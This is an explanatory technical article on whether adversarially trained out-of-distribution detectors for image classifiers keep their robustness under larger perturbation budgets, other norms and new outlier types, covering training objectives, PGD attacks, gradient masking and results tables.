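# Whether adversarially trained out-of-distribution detectors generalize to unseen perturbation budgets, norms and outlier types

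## What is an adversarially trained out-of-distribution detector, and what would it have to generalize to?

An image classifier assigns every input to one of the classes in its training data, even inputs that belong to none of them. A classifier of animals and vehicles will label a house number as some animal or vehicle, often with high confidence. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector guards against this by computing a score for each input and rejecting those whose scores are untypical of in-distribution data, meaning data from the same source as the labelled training set. A person or a fallback system can then handle the rejected inputs. Many detectors work well on ordinary photographs but fail when someone deliberately alters an OOD input. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) still describes leading detectors as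 highly susceptible to such attacks. In adversarial training, one defence, developers attack their own model during training and teach it to respond correctly. They choose beforehand how large the attacks are, how to measure that size, and which images to attack, but an attacker can choose differently.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) gives an example using several classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as dog, ship and truck. Each classifier received a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of these classes. An ordinary network was overconfident. A network trained with outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to have low confidence on a large collection of other images, gave the chimpanzee low confidence. The researchers then searched for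 the change to the photograph that would most increase this second network's confidence, changing each colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1) by at most 0.01. This hardly visible change made the network overconfident. A network trained with ACET, which also attacks the training outliers, kept its confidence low on the altered image, but this was a mild test because the search had targeted the other network.

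### Scores, thresholds and measures of error

The simplest detection score is the classifier's highest class probability. For an input $x$ the network outputs $K$ numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$s(x) = \max_k\, p_k(x), \qquad \text{where} \quad p_k(x) = \frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\exp f_1(x) + \dots + \exp f_K(x)}.$$

With ten classes, $s(x)$ ranges from 10%, when the network spreads its probability evenly, to 100%. The detector accepts $x$ as in-distribution if $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ and rejects it otherwise. Developers don't know in advance which OOD inputs will turn up, so they usually set $\tau$ using in-distribution data alone, often so that the detector accepts 95% of it. The false positive rate at 95% is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at this threshold.

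The other common measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input, so that 100% means perfect separation and 50% is chance. Take an invented test with twenty in-distribution images, of which one scores 0.35, one 0.60 and the remaining eighteen 0.90. Accepting nineteen of the twenty puts the threshold at 0.60. Four OOD inputs then give these results before and after an attack:

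| | Scores of the four OOD inputs | Accepted at 0.60 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.12, 0.20, 0.50, 0.75 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 77 of 80 pairs (96%) |
| After the attack | 0.50, 0.80, 0.95, 0.99 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 37 of 80 pairs (46%) |

Each of the twenty images is compared with each of the four OOD inputs, which gives 80 pairs. Before the attack, the image at 0.35 wins two of its comparisons, the image at 0.60 wins three, and the other eighteen win all 72 of theirs, for a total of 77. After the attack the total drops to 37, below the 40 expected by chance. Real detectors can do far worse. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that an attack raised the false positive rate of outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 from 3.66% to 99.94%.

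Adversarial AUROC is the AUROC measured under an attack. It is an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC, because a stronger attack may exist. Guaranteed AUROC is calculated from a mathematical bound on the detector's score, so no attack within the stated limits can push the AUROC below it.

The term "false positive rate" has two definitions, which swap the roles of in-distribution and OOD inputs, so results under one can't be compared with results under the other. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counts the in-distribution inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. The treatment of ties also affects AUROC. The usual formula counts a tie as half a win, so a useless classifier that gives 10% to every class on every input still gets 50%. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore also define a conservative version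 that gives no credit for ties.

### Three training objectives

Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, adds a second term to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[H(u, p(x'))\big], \qquad H(u,p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $D_{\text{in}}$ for the labelled training data, $D_{\text{out}}$ for the set of outliers, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the named dataset. The first term is small when the network gives the correct class $y$ a high probability. In the second term, $u$ is the uniform distribution, which assigns $1/K$ to every class, and $H$ is the cross-entropy between it and the network's prediction. With ten classes, $H$ is smallest, about 2.30, when the prediction is exactly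 uniform. If the network predicts 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others, $H$ is 4.15. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts; Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images. For CIFAR-10, they took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after removing everything that also appears in CIFAR.

The second term looks only at the outliers themselves. Nothing in it concerns an image that differs from an outlier by 0.01 per colour value, and there the chimpanzee attack succeeded. ACET, short for adversarial confidence enhanced training, closes this gap by charging the network for the worst point in a whole neighbourhood of each outlier:

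$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x'\|\le\epsilon} H(u, p(z))\Big].$$

The point $z$ ranges over a ball around the outlier $x'$, which is the set of all images whose distance from $x'$ is at most the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change in any single colour value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The norm and the budget together define the threat model, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make.

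The name ACET covers several threat models. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) introduced the method with artificial noise images as outliers and an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Its inner loss was the logarithm of the highest class probability, which the uniform prediction also minimizes. Bitterwolf and colleagues retrained ACET for CIFAR-10 with Tiny Images as outliers and an L-infinity budget of 0.01. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) used Tiny Images with an L2 budget of 1.0. A result for ACET is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

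An attacker can also work from the other side and alter a legitimate input, say a stop sign, until the detector rejects it. ACET offers no defence by design here, since its first term uses unaltered images. RATIO, the method of Augustin and colleagues, puts a maximization into both terms:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\epsilon_i} -\log p_y(z)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x'\|_2\le\epsilon_o} H(u, p(z))\Big].$$

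The in-distribution budget $\epsilon_i$ and the outlier budget $\epsilon_o$ can differ. For CIFAR-10, $\epsilon_i$ was 0.25 or 0.5 and $\epsilon_o$ was 1.0, all in the L2 norm. Augustin and colleagues interpret $\lambda$ as the expected ratio of OOD to in-distribution inputs in use. In the same year, Chen, Li and colleagues arrived at the same objective with the L-infinity norm and called it ALOE (*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, 2020).

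The first term alone is not enough, because it makes the network resistant to small changes only near the known classes. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers trained this way and found that attacks starting from OOD images reached their target class up to four times as often as attacks starting from in-distribution images.

### How PGD approximates the inner maximum

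Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of realistic size, so training relies on an approximation. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of adversarial training. For the L-infinity norm one step is

$$z_{t+1} = \Pi\big(z_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_z L(z_t))\big),$$

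where $L$ is the inner loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $\nabla_z L$ the gradient, which gives for each colour value the direction of change that raises the loss. The search starts at the outlier or at a random point near it. Every colour value moves by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings back whatever has left the ball or the valid range from 0 to 1: with a budget of 0.01, a value that began at 0.500 and has reached 0.513 returns to 0.510. After a fixed number of steps the search stops, and the training procedure updates the weights as if the altered image had been the training example all along. For the L2 norm the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens the total change whenever it exceeds the budget.

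Hein and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.0075, which add up to exactly their budget of 0.3. Augustin and colleagues found that 20 steps were often too few to come near the maximum around an outlier, and that pure ACET models then gradually lost robustness during training. They raised the number to 40 as training went on. A detector can thus lack robustness even under the threat model it was trained on.

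### Where a test can depart from training

Adversarial outlier training, the common name for ACET and its relatives, penalizes confidence inside the balls around the training outliers. The loss does not constrain confidence on OOD inputs outside those balls, so the network's behaviour there depends on how it extrapolates, and there is no general reason to expect low confidence. Hein and colleagues proved that in networks built from the common ReLU unit, under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by an ever larger factor drives the confidence in some class towards 100%, whatever the training loss was. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because their colour values are bounded, but it shows that low confidence near the outliers need not spread outwards.

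If the confidence is low everywhere in a ball, it is also low everywhere in any set inside that ball, so transfer to those sets follows by logic. Every other kind of transfer needs its own test.

The **budget** can grow while everything else stays the same. Training at 0.01 does not constrain the detector between 0.01 and 0.02, and some methods discourage extra margin. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) adopts a training term that favours constant output more strongly within the budget than beyond it, because excessive margins reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

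Changing the **norm** changes the shape of the region. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values. If each value moves by 0.01, the L2 length of the change is 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55, so an L2 ball of radius 1.0 contains the whole L-infinity ball of radius 0.01. The same L2 ball also allows an attacker to move one colour value from 0 to 1, which is a hundred times the L-infinity budget. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, a common choice in robustness tests, the L2 length can reach 1.74, so neither ball contains the other.

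The **kind of distortion** may have no natural budget. Fog, blur or compression can shift thousands of colour values by more than any budget above, though these changes aren't designed to fool the detector. The ATOM study made 75 corrupted versions of each OOD image, from 15 corruption types at five severities, and kept the one the detector scored as most in-distribution. The ATOM detector's robustness to L-infinity attacks did not extend to these corruptions. With CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, as the in-distribution data, it wrongly accepted 39% of OOD inputs under an L-infinity attack and 93% under corruption.

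Changing only the attack algorithm is different from changing the perturbation budget, norm or outlier type. For example, *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains on one attack algorithm and tests against others. This shows how well the attacks explore a given region of perturbations, but not how the detector performs outside it.

The **outlier dataset** determines where the balls are centred. Even without an attack, a detector trained on one type of outlier can fail to detect another. Hendrycks and colleagues tried noisy versions of images as outliers, but the classifier memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new OOD inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that outlier exposure with natural images helped a CIFAR-10 model on most benchmarks of unfamiliar classes but not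 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A larger budget widens the ball around a photograph without moving its centre, so success at larger budgets doesn't show that a detector will work on digits.

**Semantic closeness** to the known classes can vary even within one dataset. Researchers call OOD inputs "near" when they show new classes in a familiar style and "far" when the style differs too. For CIFAR-10, the photographs in CIFAR-100 are near and pictures of house numbers are far. Near inputs create a conflict between the two terms of the objective. CIFAR-10 has a truck class and CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks, so the first term rewards confidence on truck features, while the second penalizes it if a pickup truck is among the outliers. Far outliers don't create this conflict, and a network can learn to reject them by style alone. *RODEO* (2025) reports that outlier exposure is highly sensitive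 to the distance between the outliers and the known classes, and proposes that adversarial training needs outliers that are diverse and near the known classes but still recognizably different from them.

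## How can a tester tell real robustness from an attack that failed?

Suppose a detector trained against an L-infinity budget of 0.01 still has an adversarial AUROC of 80% at a budget of 0.03. Its robustness may have carried over to the larger budget, or the attack may have missed changes that would have fooled it. The measured AUROC can't distinguish these explanations because it is only an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC. A weaker attack leaves the AUROC closer to its value on unaltered images, which makes the transfer look better. Tests of transfer are especially prone to this error because researchers tune an attack's step size and starting points for one threat model, and the same settings may work badly in another.

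### Why gradients vanish around outliers

PGD needs a gradient to follow. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If every unit in a layer receives a negative input, the layer outputs only zeros, and small changes to the image no longer affect later layers. The score is then constant and its gradient is exactly zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that this is unlikely to happen throughout a ball around an in-distribution image, because a classifier that predicts well there has to respond to its input. Around an outlier, however, the training rewards a constant output.

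When the gradient is zero, a PGD step leaves the image unchanged. Suppose an invented detector's score depends only on δ, the change to a single colour value, and the budget is 0.01. The score is 10% for every δ up to 0.008, then climbs steeply to 90%. PGD that starts at the unaltered image, where δ is 0, stays there and finds a score of only 10%. A random start between −0.01 and 0.01 lands on the slope one time in ten, so five random starts have only a 41% chance of finding the weakness. In an image with 3,072 colour values, the slope can cover a far smaller share of the allowed changes.

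In gradient masking, a model looks more robust than it is because its gradients mislead the attacker. Rounding can also cause gradient masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in voting-ballot classifiers that often gave one class a probability of 100%, and traced the zeros to the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

Bitterwolf and colleagues encountered gradient masking when they attacked their own detectors for MNIST digits with a budget of 0.3. They used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, with 500 steps and five restarts. Random starts from anywhere within this budget often failed because such a large random change moved the image into a flat region, where there is no gradient. They therefore started within 0.01 of the original image. They also added an attack that started from a high-contrast version of the image, made by raising every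 pixel value above 0.7 to 1 and lowering every other value by 0.3, to a minimum of 0. Whenever a step failed to raise the confidence, this attack undid the step and halved the step size, since a long step can easily end in a flat region.

Finally, they started the attack on each model from the altered images that had worked best against the other models. Without these transferred starts, a method called CEDA appeared much more robust than it was, even though it involves no adversarial training. Outlier exposure, which differs from CEDA only in a detail of the loss, did not show the same false robustness, so a tester can't predict masking from the training objective.

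### Attacking the score that the detector uses

In this kind of work, training lowers a score around outliers, the attacker raises it, and the detector compares it with a threshold. Researchers don't always use the same score for all three. In the doctoral thesis *Applications of Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Machine Learning*, Megyeri (2023) tested what happens when the scores differ. The thesis compares four scores: the highest class probability, the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution, the highest raw output $f_k(x)$, and log-sum-exp, $\log \sum_k \exp f_k(x)$, which is a smooth approximation to the highest raw output.

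An attack can raise one detection score and lower another. If all ten raw outputs are 0, the highest class probability is 10% and log-sum-exp is 2.30. An attacker can raise that probability to 94% by pushing nine of the outputs down to −5, but log-sum-exp then falls to 0.06, so a detector that thresholds log-sum-exp becomes more likely to reject the image. If the attacker instead raises all ten outputs to 5, log-sum-exp rises to 7.30 and the highest class probability stays at 10%.

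The table gives Megyeri's AUROCs, averaged over 13 OOD test sets, for a small CIFAR-10 network trained with log-sum-exp. The attack altered in-distribution and OOD images by up to 8/255 in the L-infinity norm.

| Score attacked | Detector uses log-sum-exp | Detector uses highest raw output | Detector uses highest class probability | Detector uses cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | 56% | 58% | 62% | 56% |
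| Highest raw output | 61% | 57% | 44% | 55% |
| Highest class probability | 82% | 73% | 32% | 61% |
| Cross-entropy | 73% | 70% | 51% | 38% |

In every column, the attack on the detector's own score gives the lowest AUROC. If a detector uses log-sum-exp as its score, a tester who attacked the highest class probability instead would report an AUROC of 82%, while attacking log-sum-exp lowers it to 56%.

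Megyeri condenses such a table into the minimax AUROC:

$$\max_{d}\,\min_{a}\,\text{AUROC}(d,a),$$

where $d$ is the score used for detection and $a$ the score attacked. The attacker knows $d$ and picks the most damaging $a$; the defender picks the $d$ whose worst case is best. Here the result is 57%, for the highest raw output, with log-sum-exp just behind. It is still an upper bound, since the minimum covers only four attacks.

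A method can also look less robust than it could be if its detection score doesn't match its training loss. RATIO, which trains adversarially on both in-distribution images and outliers, uses the cross-entropy in training but the highest class probability for detection. When Megyeri attacked both kinds of image, switching the detector to the cross-entropy raised the worst-case AUROC of one RATIO network from 69% to 73%.

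### Attacks on one side or on both

That network was RATIO-0.25, named after its in-distribution training budget. Using the highest class probability as the detection score, Megyeri measured an AUROC of 95% on unaltered images and 83% when the attack changed OOD inputs by up to 1.0 in the L2 norm. The AUROC fell to 69% when the attack also changed in-distribution images by up to 0.5.

AUROC compares the scores of in-distribution and OOD inputs in pairs, and a two-sided attack moves both scores toward each other. If an in-distribution image scores 0.90 and an OOD input 0.50, raising the OOD score to 0.80 leaves their order intact, but also lowering the in-distribution score to 0.70 reverses it. The larger in-distribution budget seems to explain only about two of the fourteen points in RATIO-0.25's last drop. That budget, 0.5, was twice the one used in its training, but RATIO-0.5, which was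 trained with 0.5, had the same AUROC under the one-sided attack and still fell to 71% under the two-sided one.

The measured gap between two methods also depends on which inputs are attacked. Megyeri compared a small network whose adversarial training included outliers with one trained without them. When only OOD inputs were attacked, the first network had a minimax AUROC of 83% and the second 69%. When both in-distribution and OOD inputs were attacked, the first fell to 61% and the second to 41%, which is worse than chance.

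A one-sided test can be enough for a one-sided claim, such as that nobody can disguise an OOD input as a known class, but it does not measure whether attacks can make the detector reject legitimate inputs. Some papers also use "adversarial robustness" to mean something else. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, distinguish attacks that fool the detector from attacks that only make the underlying classifier choose a wrong class. They study the second kind, testing whether the detector flags the altered image. A good result there does not show that the detector would withstand an attack on its own score.

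### A re-evaluation that broke two published defences

Chen and colleagues reported that ATOM, which trains adversarially on outliers selected for their difficulty, was substantially robust at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and that their retrained version of ACET was somewhat less robust. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) attacked the same trained networks with a budget of 0.01, less than a third of the original.

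| Detector and in-distribution data | Chen and colleagues, 40 steps, budget 8/255 | Same budget, 100 steps and 5 restarts | Meinke and colleagues, budget 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 83.8% | 8.6% to 40.0% |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 78.1% | 76.3% | 80.5% to 98.3% |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 88.0% | 82.3% | 0.2% to 15.0% |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | 48.8% | 0.0% to 2.1% |

The original figures are averages over six OOD test sets, and the new ones are ranges over four. Only SVHN, a set of house numbers, appears in both groups, so the columns mostly cover different test sets. The difference in budget makes the new result stronger, however, because a budget of 8/255 permits every change that a budget of 0.01 permits. The CIFAR-10 version of ATOM scored 8.6% on SVHN at 0.01, so its true worst case on the same images at 8/255 can't be higher.

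Chen and colleagues used ordinary PGD with fixed steps of 1/255. Their stronger version, with more steps and restarts, lowered the AUROC by only 2 to 11 points, so more of the same search would probably not have exposed the weakness. Meinke and colleagues combined several kinds of search and kept the worst result for each image. They ran Auto-PGD with 500 steps and five restarts, and PGD with adaptive steps from seven starting points: a low-contrast version of the image, three random points in the perturbation ball and three copies with very little noise. They also ran Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

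All of these searches maximized the score used for detection. Chen and colleagues had attacked ACET through the cross-entropy instead of the highest class probability, but this probably explains little. The same mismatch made a difference of about one point in a small network that Megyeri trained on the cross-entropy, when the attack altered only OOD inputs. Broadly, the original tests lacked varied starting points, adaptive step sizes, and a gradient-free search. The published comparison doesn't show which of these mattered most.

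The CIFAR-10 version of ACET withstood the attack on all four test sets, though this may be due more to that network than to the method. When Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET on CIFAR-10 with other outliers and a budget of 0.01, its adversarial AUROC was between 3.7% and 40.2%. They observed that training ACET or ATOM sometimes produces almost no robustness. There is also some evidence that their attack was strong, because it brought the AUROC of their own certified detector within 1.4 points of its proven lower limit on all the main test sets. The attack could still be weaker on networks with flatter outputs, and they thought it quite possible that a better one would lower the results for ATOM and ACET further. Three years later, Lorenz and colleagues still listed ATOM among adversarially robust detectors.

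### Tests of newer detectors

Developers now test their own detectors with more varied attacks. In 2025, Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested HALO with attacks on in-distribution images, on OOD inputs and on both. They also swapped altered images between HALO and ATD, another robust detector, and adapted Square Attack. The swapped images and Square Attack were somewhat weaker than the gradient attack. This is reassuring, because an attacker without gradients knows less about the model, so a stronger result would have been a sign of masking. It isn't conclusive, because a flat score also gives a random search little guidance. They also found that their gradient attack stopped improving at about 40 steps, but this is weaker evidence because the extra steps revealed so little about ATOM.

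Randomness in a detector also makes robustness harder to test, because the gradient changes from one run to the next. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) studies a related task, finding defects in photographs of manufactured products, and its defence includes random shifts. An attack adapted to this defence averaged the gradient over ten shifts at every step. At 8/255, it reduced the AUROC to 67%, 63% and 55% on three datasets, in most cases 5 to 10 points lower than ordinary PGD did, though on one dataset it was slightly weaker than PGD.

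Stoica and colleagues got the opposite result in 2026 with ROSS, a detector that smooths its scores by adding noise. Their standard attack targets the score before smoothing. When they attacked the complete detector on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the AUROC was about 3 points higher, so attacking the detector's actual score was less effective. Either the unsmoothed score is the better target, or the five noise samples used for each gradient were too few. Attacking the score the detector actually uses is therefore a good default, but a tester should try both targets and keep the lower AUROC.

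### What a claim of transfer has to show

A detector must be robust under its training threat model before a tester can measure whether that robustness transfers. ATOM's CIFAR networks were not robust even at less than a third of their training budget. The tester should therefore run the same strong set of attacks under both the training threat model and the new one, tuning the settings separately for each. The detection score, the test sets and the choice of whether to attack in-distribution inputs, outliers or both must stay the same, because a change in any of them could also explain a difference between the two results.

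When only the budget changes, every altered image found at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one, so the tester can use these images as starting points there. The true worst-case AUROC cannot rise as the budget grows, so if the measured value rises, the attack is at fault. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports such irregular behaviour from Auto-PGD on one of its ballot classifiers. The attacks should also succeed against an undefended network. In the tests by Meinke and colleagues, the AUROC of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell below 1% on all four main test sets. Success there is necessary but not enough, because an ordinary network has not been trained to be flat around outliers.

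A tester also needs separate results for each norm and test set. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, found a worst-case gap of 23.5 points that did not show up in single-norm tests. Averages over test sets can hide even larger gaps. A version of ATOM that Meinke and colleagues retrained on CIFAR-10 had an adversarial AUROC of 98% on one set of shrunken scene photographs, but only 22% on held-out images from the same collection as its training outliers.

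## Does robustness last when the perturbation is larger than in training?

In 2020, Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors against perturbations larger than those used in training. They raised the L-infinity budget from 0.3 to 0.4 for detectors trained on MNIST digits, from 0.03 to 0.06 for those trained on SVHN house numbers, and from 0.01 to 0.03 for those trained on CIFAR-10. The results varied widely. For detectors trained with ACET that had to reject CIFAR-100 photographs, doubling the budget lowered the SVHN detector's adversarial AUROC only from 99.4% to 90.4%, while tripling it lowered the CIFAR-10 detector's from 74.5% to 34.5%, far below chance.

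The tests also included GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), which trains on a proven bound instead of an attack. Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that GOOD generalizes better than ACET to larger budgets. The way the bound works gives some reason to expect this.

### Training on a proven bound

ACET penalizes the highest confidence that PGD finds in a ball around each outlier, which may be lower than the true maximum. GOOD instead penalizes an upper bound on the true maximum. If that bound is small, no point in the ball can have high confidence.

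Interval bound propagation computes this quantity in three steps. The first step follows intervals through the network. Each colour value of the image can lie anywhere from $x-\epsilon$ to $x+\epsilon$, which limits the possible values of every unit in the first layer, which in turn limits those in the second, and so on. A positive weight passes an increase on as an increase, and a negative weight turns it into a decrease. The upper end of a unit's interval therefore combines positive weights with upper ends and negative weights with lower ends:

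$$\overline{h}_i = \text{ReLU}\big(\max(W_i,0)\,\overline{h}_{i-1} + \min(W_i,0)\,\underline{h}_{i-1} + b_i\big),$$

$$\underline{h}_i = \text{ReLU}\big(\max(W_i,0)\,\underline{h}_{i-1} + \min(W_i,0)\,\overline{h}_{i-1} + b_i\big).$$

Here $\underline{h}_i$ and $\overline{h}_i$ are the lower and upper bounds for layer $i$, $W_i$ and $b_i$ are its weights and biases, and the maximum and minimum apply to each weight separately.

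The second step bounds the differences between the raw class outputs $f_k$ and $f_l$, because the class probabilities depend only on these differences. The last layer is linear, with a row of weights $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$ for each class, so the same rule gives an upper bound on each difference:

$$D_{kl} = \max(w_k-w_l,0)\,\overline{h} + \min(w_k-w_l,0)\,\underline{h} + b_k - b_l,$$

where $\underline{h}$ and $\overline{h}$ belong to the layer before the last.

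The third step turns these bounds into a bound on confidence. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $\exp f_k$ shows that the probability of class $k$ equals $1/\sum_l \exp(-(f_k-f_l))$. Replacing each difference with its upper bound can only raise this value, so

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} s(z) \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l \exp(-D_{kl})}.$$

An invented network illustrates the arithmetic. It has two inputs, two hidden units, $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-0.5)$, and two class outputs, $f_1 = 2h_1+h_2$ and $f_2 = h_1+2h_2$.

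| | Unaltered input | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| $h_1$ | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.5 |
| $h_2$ | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.8 |
| $f_1-f_2 = h_1-h_2$ | −0.3 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.5 |
| $f_2-f_1 = h_2-h_1$ | 0.3 | at most 0.6 | at most 0.8 |
| Highest class probability | 57% | at most 65% | at most 69% |

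The bound is somewhat loose. At a budget of 0.1, the true maximum confidence is 62%, reached at $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.5$. The method treats the two hidden units as if they could vary independently, but no input makes $h_2$ equal to 0.6 and $h_1$ equal to 0. Bounding $f_1$ and $f_2$ separately and then subtracting would give an even looser bound, with a difference of 1.3 and a confidence of 79%. The calculation works for any budget, including those not used in training, as the last column shows.

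GOOD doesn't train on the confidence bound directly, because in an untrained network the values of $D_{kl}$ are enormous. It adds this term for each outlier to the usual classification loss:

$$\log\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max_{k,l} D_{kl}\big)^2 + 1\Big).$$

The logarithm keeps the term from overwhelming the classification loss, and the term is zero when all class outputs are equal throughout the ball. In the example above, it is 0.17 at a budget of 0.1. Training is still delicate, so for CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues raised the budget gradually over about 200 of 900 passes through the data. When they applied the full term from the start, the network collapsed to a uniform prediction for every input and never recovered.

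The number after the name is the percentage of outliers to which the worst-case term applies. GOOD-100 applies it to all of them, while GOOD-80 applies it to the 80% in each batch with the lowest bounds and trains for low confidence on only the unaltered image for the rest. Training on CIFAR-10 requires this exception because Tiny Images still contains pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after filtering, and enforcing low confidence around those pictures would also lower confidence on real CIFAR-10 images.

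To keep $D_{kl}$ small, GOOD has to limit how much each layer widens the intervals. Smaller weights do this, and they also limit the effect of changes beyond the training budget. ACET has no such constraint, since its training only requires that PGD find no confident point inside the ball. But GOOD's advantage isn't guaranteed, because a ReLU unit whose input stays negative throughout the training ball has an output interval of zero width. The unit can switch on in a larger ball, and the bounds can then grow faster than the budget.

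### Results beyond the training budget

The most demanding test used CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD inputs. The attack changed only the OOD inputs.

| Detector | No attack | Attack at 0.01 (training budget) | Attack at 0.03 | Guaranteed AUROC at 0.01 and 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.3% | 13.0% | 4.5% | 0%, 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.4% | 0%, 0% |
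| ACET | 90.7% | 74.5% | 34.5% | 0%, 0% |
| GOOD-80 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 36.0% | 42.3%, 32.6% |
| GOOD-100 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 47.9% | 54.2%, 46.5% |

ACET's robustness declines gradually beyond the training budget. Its AUROC drops by 16 points over the first 0.01 of budget, which training covered, and by an average of 20 points for each further 0.01. At three times the training budget, ACET is still well ahead of outlier exposure, so some protection carries over, but its AUROC of 34.5% is too low to be useful for telling in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs apart.

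When the budget grows, AUROC under attack falls by 12 points for GOOD-80 and 40 for ACET. The guaranteed values show that GOOD-80's small loss is not an artefact of a weak attack. Its true AUROC lies between 42.3% and 48.2% at the smaller budget and between 32.6% and 36.0% at the larger one, so its true loss is between 6 and 16 points. ACET's true loss is unknown because interval bounds give no guarantee for that network at either budget.

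A small loss means little, however, because GOOD-80 was already below chance at its training budget. It gave CIFAR-10 test images an average confidence of 64.1% and unaltered CIFAR-100 images only 23.1%, but its proven upper limit on confidence for the CIFAR-100 images within the 0.01 ball averaged 64.4%, slightly above the CIFAR-10 average. GOOD-100's AUROC had even less room to fall. A detector that gave every input the same score would have an AUROC of 50% at every budget, and although GOOD-100 is not that extreme, even without an attack it separated the two datasets less well than an ordinary network did. At the training budget, the developer of a CIFAR-10 detector would have good reason to prefer ACET, but at three times that budget neither method works.

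The case for GOOD is better on the other datasets:

| In-distribution data and OOD inputs | Budgets | ACET, adversarial AUROC | GOOD-100, adversarial AUROC | GOOD-100, guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.3 → 0.4 | 98.4% → 91.3% | 96.5% → 92.0% | 78.0% → 48.8% |
| MNIST and handwritten letters | 0.3 → 0.4 | 61.5% → 47.8% | 53.8% → 39.1% | 3.3% → 0.8% |
| SVHN and CIFAR-100 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 99.4% → 90.4% | 97.7% → 91.7% | 97.3% → 80.6% |
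| SVHN and uniform noise | 0.03 → 0.06 | 96.3% → 58.6% | 99.9% → 99.8% | 99.8% → 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.01 → 0.03 | 88.0% → 49.1% | 58.9% → 52.1% | 56.9% → 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 and classrooms | 0.01 → 0.03 | 91.2% → 47.7% | 61.5% → 53.8% | 61.0% → 52.2% |

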